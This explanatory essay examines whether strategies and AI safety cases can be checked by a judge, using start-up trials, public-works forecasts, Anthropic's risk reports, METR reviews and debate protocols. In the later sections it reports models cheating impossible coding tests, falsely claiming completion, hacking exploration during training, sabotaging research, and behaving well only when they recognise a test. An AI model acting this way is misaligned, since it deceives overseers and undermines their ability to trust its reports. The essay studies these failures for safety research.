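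Without that comparison, even success is hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "AI safety via debate" and is now the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on such a comparison to explain the company's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a careful AI company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. To weigh these two effects, a judge would need to see a world without Anthropic.

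Parts of the claim are easier to check. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A researcher could ask the companies whether this is true. Their answers would show whether good practices spread, but not whether they spread fast enough to make up for the faster race.

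### Founders who wrote down a theory

Stating the reasons for a strategy can still improve it. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo et al., 2020) describes a randomised trial that followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. Trainers also taught one group to state a theory of their business, derive predictions from it and test them.

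For example, a founder who wants to deliver meals to night-shift nurses might assume that the hospital canteen closes too early, that nurses would order before work, and that they would pay £9. If most nurses turn out to bring food from home, the founder knows which part of the plan has failed. A founder with only a general feeling that nurses would like the service might blame the menu.

Founders who learned this method were more likely to make a radical change to their business, such as selling to different customers, and they earned more revenue. In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) added three trials, in Milan, Turin and London, for a combined 11,463 observations of 759 firms, 643 of them from the new trials. In all three new trials, founders who learned the method were more likely to abandon their idea, which the first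 trial had been too small to show consistently.

The larger study also revised the finding about radical changes. The method made founders more likely to change direction once or twice, and less likely to never change or to change three or more times. The researchers suggest that a theory helps founders search more efficiently for a better idea and makes them doubt their current one more. They think doubt had the stronger effect, because more of the founders using the method gave up.

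They count giving up as a good result, because it frees a founder's time and money for something better. But nobody knows what the abandoned businesses would have earned, so a founder who was right to stop looks the same in the data as one who gave up too soon. The higher revenue is some evidence that the method did more than discourage people. Firms that changed direction once or twice also tended to perform better, but this is only a correlation. Founders with promising ideas may have needed fewer changes.

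The 2024 study is the only replication listed in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies. Some of the people who ran the original trial also wrote the 2024 study, and its combined results include the original firms. Results from an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

The trials are good evidence for writing a plan in a form that events can contradict, but much weaker evidence that a judge can assess the plan beforehand. The founders could test their theories on customers while the business was still small. The trials didn't measure whether an investor who read two of those theories could tell which business would succeed.

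### Forecasts written to win approval

Promoters of a railway or a bridge must persuade a judge before they build. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, with the forecasts made when governments decided to build. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

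In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the same researchers examined traffic forecasts for 210 projects. On average, the railways attracted about half the passengers that their promoters had forecast. Road forecasts did not systematically overestimate traffic, but half were wrong by more than 20% in one direction or the other.

These forecasts came with written justifications, and a reviewer could check much of the arithmetic. A passenger forecast might multiply the number of people near the line by the average number of trips each makes and the share of those trips they would make by train. If all three figures are 26% too high and an opponent can challenge only one, the judge might correct that figure, but the forecast would still be 59% too high.

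Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters often understate costs deliberately to win approval. They argued that honest mistakes should fall in both directions and become smaller with experience. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) offered another explanation that doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose ten railway lines would each cost £100 million, and honest planners estimate £80 million for five of them and £120 million for the other five. If a government builds the five lines with the lowest estimates, each will cost 25% more than forecast.

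This kind of selection is awkward for debate, because a judge who compares two plans will tend to pick the one whose errors make it look better. Bob can correct this only if he can find the errors in Alice's plan, but in the example even the planners don't know which estimates are too low.

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, uses the comparison classes that good forecasters rely on in tournaments. The forecaster:

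1. chooses a group of similar projects that people have already finished;
2. works out how far each one exceeded its budget;
3. raises the new estimate by enough to have covered a chosen share of those projects.

Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004. For rail projects, its guidance implied adding 40% to the basic cost for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. An early test was a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated £320 million, a basic cost of about £255 million plus roughly 25% for things going wrong. The record of past projects implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

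A city councillor could check this correction by looking at the list of past projects and doing one multiplication. However, the calculation uses only the tram line's basic cost and type, so a carefully planned line and a careless one would get the same 57%. The councillor has checked a claim about how rail projects usually turn out. That claim is a good reason to distrust the £320 million figure, but it is no reason to prefer this route to another, or a tram to more buses.

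The councillor must also decide whether a street tram belongs with railways or with roadworks, the same difficulty that the generality problem raises for an adviser's record. If Alice argues that her plan is better than others in its class, she has to show that the difference made past projects cheaper. And once promoters know about the correction, they can cancel out a 57% increase by cutting the basic estimate by 36% beforehand.

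MaineHealth could use the method for some of its questions because it can study the 238 earlier closures of rural maternity units. It could compare what those hospitals expected with how many women later gave birth on the way to a hospital. A company deciding how fast to build a new kind of AI has no comparable past cases to study.

### Six weeks before a training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main explanation, which was that Anthropic had decided the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Anthropic was also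 moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The company's statements differ in how far anyone outside it could check them:

| Anthropic's statement | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Pretraining will start in January or later instead of November | Someone with access to internal plans could compare the old and new schedules |
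| The weights need better protection first | A security team could test the defences, but publishing the weak points would help thieves |
| Alignment needs to improve first | Tests can measure particular failures, but not everything the word covers |
| More than 100 employees are moving to safety work | Staff records would confirm the moves, but not what they achieve |
| No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay | A single leaked report could disprove this, but it is very hard to prove |
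| Six weeks is a substantial delay in this race | Anyone can compare the dates when companies release models, but not the models they keep private |

The general public can only compare release dates. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. This is reasonable, but it depends on an employee who knows the original schedule and is willing to speak.

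Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, whose staff could verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

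The public still may not see the reasons behind an evaluator's verdict. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment.

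Even if every statement in the table is true, the delay might achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tested the six-week delay in a model of how AI development may speed up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On that estimate, dangerous capabilities are postponed by about 94% less than the training run, because research continues during the delay.

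Amodei also expected smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. He may have meant the delay to the next model, while Lifland's figure is for dangerous capabilities, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. If they do, the disagreement is about how much of Anthropic's progress depends on starting large training runs on time. The company's records would help settle that, but most people who want to judge the strategy can't see them.

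The forecasters expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasters' model gives a median delay of about two weeks to fully automating AI research and four weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work. The wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its result doesn't independently confirm the project's forecasts.

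Two or three days may also be the wrong measure, and a judge can't evaluate the delay until both sides agree on its purpose. Amodei's aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) was to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, and by that standard three days is almost nothing. But the stated purpose of the November delay was narrower. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before.

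This reflects a larger disagreement about whether to halt or slow AI development. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, argued that stopping while others continue is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly and only a 60% chance when somebody else does.

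That argument is short enough for any judge, and the comparison is trivial. All the difficulty is in the two probabilities, and at most one of them will ever be tested.

### Taking one step at a time

A board or a company can avoid some of these problems by justifying each step of a strategy as it comes, instead of the whole strategy at the start. Irving and colleagues proposed something like this for AI systems that act in the world. The system would hold a separate debate for each action, because the best next action depends on what the previous one led to. The judge would then use the results so far to assess only the next action, rather than a five-year plan.

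Early tests can make a plan worth starting even when it isn't worth committing to in full. Suppose a plan costs £10 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in £25 million, and otherwise brings in nothing. On average it loses £2.5 million. If a £1 million trial showed for certain whether the plan would work, running the trial and continuing only after a success would gain £3.5 million on average.

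Real trials are sometimes wrong. If a trial passes 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, the average gain falls to £0.95 million. If it passes half of the bad ones, the approach loses £0.45 million on average, and the board would do better to drop the idea. Splitting the strategy replaces the question of whether the plan will work with the question of how well a trial predicts the result. The second question is often easier, because someone who has run many trials may have a record that a judge can check.

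In Damariscotta, a trial of a different on-call rota would be easy to stop. A six-month trial closure would be harder to reverse, because nurses would take other jobs and doctors would get out of practice. By the time the results arrived, reopening might no longer be possible.

Early results can also mislead. The first section of a tram line may attract few passengers because it doesn't yet reach the places where many people work. A founder can learn a lot from twenty customers, but a plan that works only at full size will look like a failure in every small test. The judge then has to decide whether a poor result means that the plan is flawed or only that it is incomplete, which takes the same foresight that the test was meant to replace.

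Anthropic's delay is fairly reversible. Amodei said the company would extend it if progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory, and if the delay proves pointless, the company has lost some time. Starting the training run may be irreversible, because if security is inadequate and a thief copies the weights, nobody can take them back. The company therefore has to test its security before the run, relying on simulated attacks and on arguments about what real attackers could do.

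Lifland's alternative is also a plan in steps. Governments would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The plan has a built-in test because it changes with China's response. Whether a judge can approve the pause as a trial depends on how much of the American lead it would use up. If rivals caught up during the talks, the United States could not recover its lead by resuming research.

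Small steps can also change the question that the next judge faces. Suppose a hospital stops performing caesareans at night because it is short of surgeons. Some families then choose another hospital, so births fall, and a year later the low number of births becomes a reason to close the maternity ward. Each decision has a short justification that a trustee can check. But nobody had to justify closing the ward while it was busy, and any debate about closing it now would start from a birth count that the first decision helped reduce.

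## Can a developer show that an AI system is safe to deploy?

AI companies also release models in small steps, and each release needs its own justification. A developer has to decide whether a new model might do catastrophic harm, and it can't find out by letting the model try. AI systems may soon produce much of the evidence, through research that no employee can fully check. Safety researchers want debate and decomposition to work for this decision more than for almost any other.

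Written arguments that an AI system is safe to deploy now exist. In safety-critical industries, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Anthropic published something similar in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

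Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, runs to 186 pages. Its case on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend, looks much like an argument tree, with eight main claims. One of these is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
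- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models make it unlikely.

Alice and Bob could debate any of the four subclaims. It is harder to judge whether two ratings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" add up to "very unlikely". They do if the subclaims would have to fail for separate reasons. But if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, Anthropic's current tests are misleading, and its experience with earlier models may be too. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

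*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI safety cases mostly justify a system after developers have built it, while older industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The timing affects how much a judge has to assess, because engineers who write the argument before building the system can choose a design that is easy to defend, such as running a model on computers with no outside connection.

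### Research that people cannot grade

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over safety research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). A mistake early in this process can make all the later work unreliable.

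The researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, assume that the agents doing the work are not scheming. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because safety research includes many fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Random mistakes by human graders tend to cancel out over many examples, but if graders consistently overrate a certain kind of experiment, training teaches the model to propose that kind.

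Science has often recovered from shared errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. AI developers can't rely on the same process, because the observation that corrects an overoptimistic safety assessment might be a catastrophe. They have to study substitutes, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, and judge what these show about its behaviour when the stakes are real.

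People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents doing research to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is evaluating that the task is a test.

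Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Developers can catch this because they know the tasks are impossible, but they have no such check when an agent judges that an experiment's results are reassuring.

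Splitting the work doesn't remove the need for such opinions. Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to have a hidden goal, then find a test that exposes it. Someone has to decide how far this result applies to a larger model that might have acquired a goal by accident. They could ask separately about the differences in size and origin, but each answer is still a judgment on which experts may disagree. Existing proposals for debate and decomposition assume that one person can answer each such question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in safety research an open question.

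### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every judgment about a single study is right, someone still has to combine the judgments. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one triples the odds, and ten take them to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But if the shared assumption means that all ten results must come out the same way, the last nine add nothing. The odds are then only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is scheming. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would make this error even if every paper were correct.

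Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is true, the papers are otherwise independent. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. After *n* papers, the odds of safety are 1 / (0.95/3ⁿ + 0.05):

| Papers | Odds if independent | Odds with a 5% doubt about a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
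| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 18.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 20.0 to 1 |

The odds can't rise above 20 to 1, however many papers the agents write. A single study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 5% to 1% would raise that limit to 100 to 1, so it would strengthen the case more than another thousand papers like the existing ones.

In a debate, Bob has to attack the assumption behind the papers, since each paper is sound on its own. This is easy if all ten papers state the assumption. Other connections are harder to see. Agents that share weights and training data may miss the same problems, and so may the people who review their work. As with the four-sided die, a group of findings can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper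 that had ruled this out would fail at once.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine findings like these. Debate was designed for arguments whose steps together imply the conclusion. In a safety assessment, the steps produce probabilities, and the conclusion depends on how those probabilities are related. Learning the prior had the same problem with its library of statements. Prover-estimator debate can use independent evidence but doesn't check that the evidence is independent.

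### Proposed repairs

One of their suggestions, which they call compactification, is to give people less to combine. An agent would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The first agent's score would rise with the accuracy of those predictions. People could then examine a handful of studies closely instead of skimming hundreds.

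This differs from asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers, which would require people to trust its choice. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, whether or not that research is true. If ten papers share a false assumption, a new study that makes the same assumption could predict their conclusions perfectly. Reviewers would have to catch the false assumption, and they are more likely to ask what a study assumes when they have only a few to read.

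Safety engineers have also proposed drawing Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A diagram would give Bob something specific to challenge, such as a missing link between two experiments that used the same test, but he would still have to think of the link himself.

Another approach is to train agents on a task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can grade the new test.

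They therefore want experiments in which researchers know the right answer but the judges don't. Novices could use a protocol to judge questions that experts find easy, including some with connected evidence. A team could also instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team could try to find them with AI help. Either experiment could show that a protocol fails. Success would be weaker evidence, because a protocol that helps novices reach an expert's answer may not help experts with questions that nobody can answer yet.

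### A safety case built on debate

A year earlier, three of the same four researchers had worked out what debate would have to achieve. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) considered an AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

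The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They use debates to evaluate its actions along the way and continue training it in response. A separately trained version of the model then checks the finished paper in several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes them all.

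The case that this is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low during use.
4. A few errors are not enough to cause a disaster.

The first claim could fail if the model avoids certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Bob, for instance, might withhold a good objection to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They list several ways to look for it but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

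The second claim requires a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, questions whose answers don't change much with small errors, and human judges who are not systematically wrong. Step-by-step argument must also lead to the truth. Buhl and colleagues doubted this for parts of AI research, because a researcher's taste in projects may come from experience with many examples and be hard to defend by deduction. A dishonest debater might also change the meaning of a word partway through an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step would miss the change.

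The argument depends heavily on the fourth claim. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains at least ten is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes only bad actions in the next would have the same error rate, and the chance would then be one in 1,000. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, for the same reason that ten good papers are not enough. The final check on the paper might catch the sabotage, unless the judges in all the debates share the weakness the agent is exploiting.

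Buhl and colleagues called their argument "not strong with current techniques". They limited it to settings where serious harm takes many bad actions, and excluded questions that involve value judgments. They hoped a developer could combine this argument with independent ones, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internal workings, and reach a decent safety case even if each argument had flaws. The 2026 paper gives reasons to doubt that such arguments would be independent, which makes this approach harder to rely on.

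### What outside reviewers could confirm

The closest to an opposing debater so far has been METR, which reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but found several supporting subclaims weak. It thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. The reviewers were more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

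In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February risk report's section on AI systems automating research. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment as low rather than very low. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

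An argument from limited ability is attractive because it can be short. A catastrophe may require a model to do several difficult things, so a judge who sees that it can't do one of them doesn't have to determine what its goals are. The judge must still be sure that the model isn't failing on purpose, which is why Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The argument also stops holding as models improve, and a developer would then have to rely on alignment and safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found least persuasive.

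METR's October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could assess the report's reasoning but had no separate evidence to check the experiments it described. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal report contained examples, left out of the public version, that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn people who read only the public report that it was too reassuring, but those readers could not inspect the examples themselves.

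Greater access did not remove the difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. They had the facts and expertise that a hospital trustee lacks, but no agreed way to weigh the evidence.

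METR's own judgment is also hard to check against results. If it calls a model's risk low and nothing goes wrong, that outcome is almost as likely with a risk of one in 100 as with a risk of one in a million.

### Whether experts share a standard

If experts agree on what good safety research is, even when they can't fully explain why, developers could train models to match their judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how closely experts agree and how closely models match them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

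Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. This was agreement with members of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same conversation, so it can't be explained by two people persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and others were about how well a technique would work.

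The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other pair of researchers, so a harsh marker may score one proposal and a lenient marker the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

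The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Random guessing would do as well about one time in 26, and if 20 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one of them reached 60% would be roughly even. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The researchers found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

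Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small for minor differences between models to mean much, but these two results provide no evidence that models skilled at other tasks also judge research well.

The human figures suggest that experts share a standard for the clearest cases but much less so for the rest. Experts can still have skill when their agreement is low. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each researcher independently recognises it 62% of the time. Two researchers would then agree on only 53% of pairs, yet the majority view of 15 would be right about 83% of the time. If all 15 had learned the same mistaken idea of what makes a good experiment, they would agree more often, but a vote would not correct their mistake.

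TASTE can't distinguish these possibilities, because it grades models against the experts' preferences. A model that saw a flaw all the experts had missed would lose a point for it. Researchers could find out by carrying out both projects in some of the pairs and seeing which taught them more about safety, though they would still have to agree on how to judge that.

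## Do value judgments have reasons a judge can check?

Safety researchers who disagree about which of two projects is better can, at some expense, do both and compare what they learn. But trustees in Damariscotta disagree about whether a more experienced surgical team is worth a longer drive. They could know exactly how every birth in the county would go under either plan and still disagree, because one cares most about rare disasters and another about what every family goes through.

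### Where the value enters

In a debate, the two sides argue until they reach a comparison that the judge can make directly from their own values, so the debaters don't have to prove a preference. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives another path through the vacation debate that works this way. One debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The first says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second replies that it is January. The judge can check the month on a calendar and the preference by asking themselves.

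The ward decision could work the same way. The facts would determine how many extra hours of driving it takes to prevent one serious complication, and the judge would only have to say whether that is too many. Suppose closing the ward would prevent one such complication in every 1,000 births and add half an hour to each woman's journey, which comes to 500 hours of driving per complication prevented. A trustee who would accept 5,000 hours, or one who would accept no more than 50, can answer at once without putting an exact value on complications or driving time. If Bob shows that closure prevents only one complication in 10,000 births, the figure rises to 5,000 hours and the first trustee has to think again.

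However, a trustee's answer may depend on the wording. Alice can accurately describe the added travel as half an hour for each family, and Bob can accurately describe it as 500 hours on the road for each complication avoided. If the trustee accepts the travel under Alice's description but rejects it under Bob's, the answers don't show a settled preference, and the debater who words the last question wins.

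Irving and Askell did not want to train AI systems on people's first answers. They define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. They thought asking which option someone prefers in light of a particular argument might be more accurate than asking for a preference alone. A direct answer can suffer from bias, missing expertise or too little time to think. It can also depend on local custom. For example, in a game where one player entrusts money to another, the right amount to return may differ between communities.

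Irving and Askell suggested that an AI system should aim for the answer a person would give with no biases, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time. But they were unsure whether this idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

So a judge's answer to a leaf question is a good guide only if the judge would still give it, for the right reasons, after hearing further argument. It is a poor guide if the judge would keep it whatever anyone said, or if it depends on which reasons happen to come up, and psychologists have reported both problems.

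### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that people keep moral verdicts without reasons. It reports interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. One story they discussed was about a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday from college. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer challenged every reason the students gave for condemning this. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for instance, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. At first 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Some of the others said they just knew it was wrong but could not explain why. The students defended their views better when they discussed a man who steals a drug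 to save his wife.

If people hold verdicts this way, Bob can rebut every reason Alice gives and the judge's answer will stay the same. But the experiment is weak evidence of how common this is. McHugh (2018) points out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the report never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and does not give the number of students counted as dumbfounded. The 68% who still disapproved at the end include anyone who had a good reason and kept it.

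Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people do have reasons, because they do not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

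In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of what the siblings did. An interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. The average number of reasons the disapproving students gave fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the siblings' behaviour would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

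The students also dropped reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Several had said that the siblings could have harmed themselves. That risk remains a reason even if no harm followed, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Of ten students who had appealed to a moral rule, seven later said they had no strong reason.

The third study used stricter criteria. Over a semester, 53 students said whether the siblings had done wrong, whether they believed the story's claims about harm, and whether breaking a moral rule is wrong when nobody suffers. Only 14 accepted that there was no harm and thought harmless rule-breaking is acceptable, and only four of those 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, and another kept hers but gave up the view that harmless rule-breaking is acceptable. A third said he had only been reporting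 what society thinks. That left one of the 53 students who kept an unsupported verdict and could not or would not resolve the contradiction.

McHugh disputes this estimate. People may agree with a principle that a researcher suggests without having relied on it, and McHugh found that they do not reliably state such principles themselves or apply them consistently. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports that in computer-based tasks, 20% of one sample and 16% of another admitted to having no reason for their judgment. Counting bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" raised those figures to 32% and 24%. Royzman and colleagues instead read such declarations as short statements of a rule.

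In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) left out the declarations and repeated the task outside the West. The table shows how many people chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" after reading several counterarguments. The last sample came mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

| Story | 42 Chinese students | 181 Indians | 253 people, mainly Middle East and North Africa |
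|---|---|---|---|
| A man steals a drug to save his wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A brother and sister have sex | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| A laboratory assistant eats meat from a discarded corpse | 31% | 24% | not asked |
| A man breaks a promise to his dying mother | not asked | not asked | 9% |
| A family eats its dead dog | not asked | not asked | 16% |

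The second row is surprising, because anyone who condemns the push could say that it kills a person. Some participants may have had a reason but not wanted to type it. Those who said they had one had to type it on the next page, so anyone who had done this for one story knew that the other answers took less work. The true rate of dumbfounding is probably between one in 53 and the figures in the table.

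For debate, the behaviour of Royzman's 21 students matters more than the exact rate. Someone reading a transcript of those interviews would see the interviewer win almost every exchange, even though the students kept their original beliefs. If a judge behaved like these students, a debater could learn to win by making good reasons seem off limits. The opponent could object, but would first have to guess which reasons the judge had stopped mentioning.

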